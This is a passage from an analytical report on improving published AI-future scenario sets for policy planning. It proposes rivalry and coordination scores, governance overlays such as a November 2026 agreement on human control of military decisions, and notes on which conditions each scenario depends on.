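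This would take a few days and add two numbers to each scenario. It would show which combinations are missing, though it wouldn't supply them. If every scenario with a low score for coordination had a high score for rivalry, readers would at least know that the set doesn't show low coordination without high rivalry.

The new scores should describe what the stories contain. If a story is too vague to score, a blank is better than a guess, because a 3 given for lack of information would look like a prediction of moderate rivalry.

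A second remedy is a governance overlay, a short list of political changes that users apply to a published scenario. For example, they could examine how a policy would fare if the main powers signed a limited agreement, if foreign governments passed strict but incompatible laws, or if the race intensified. Applying all three changes to all five scenarios would give 15 variations, too many for one meeting, so a team could choose the one or two scenarios closest to its plans and change only the conditions on which the policy depends.

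The events of November 2026 would make a good overlay for an existing scenario. A company could take a scenario in which the United States tightens its chip controls and add an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. Almost nothing else would have to change, since the agreement affects neither the supply of chips nor the speed of AI progress. The company would quickly learn that its purchasing plans shouldn't depend on headlines about cooperation.

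Overlays work less well for large changes. A user who adds a worldwide limit on computing power to Take-Off has the same problem as with the OECD's Progress Accelerates, and also needs a new explanation for the arms race. The user is then writing a new scenario, probably with less time and expertise than the original authors had. The Government Office for Science warns that its uncertainties will interact in unpredictable ways, so a user who changes one condition may not notice which others should change with it.

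Notes on which conditions a user can safely change in each scenario, and which ones the story depends on, could reduce this burden. In Take-Off, for instance, a hotline between the rivals could be optional, but the race would have to stay. A page of such notes would take much less work than another scenario, and departments that already adapt the set would make fewer inconsistent changes.
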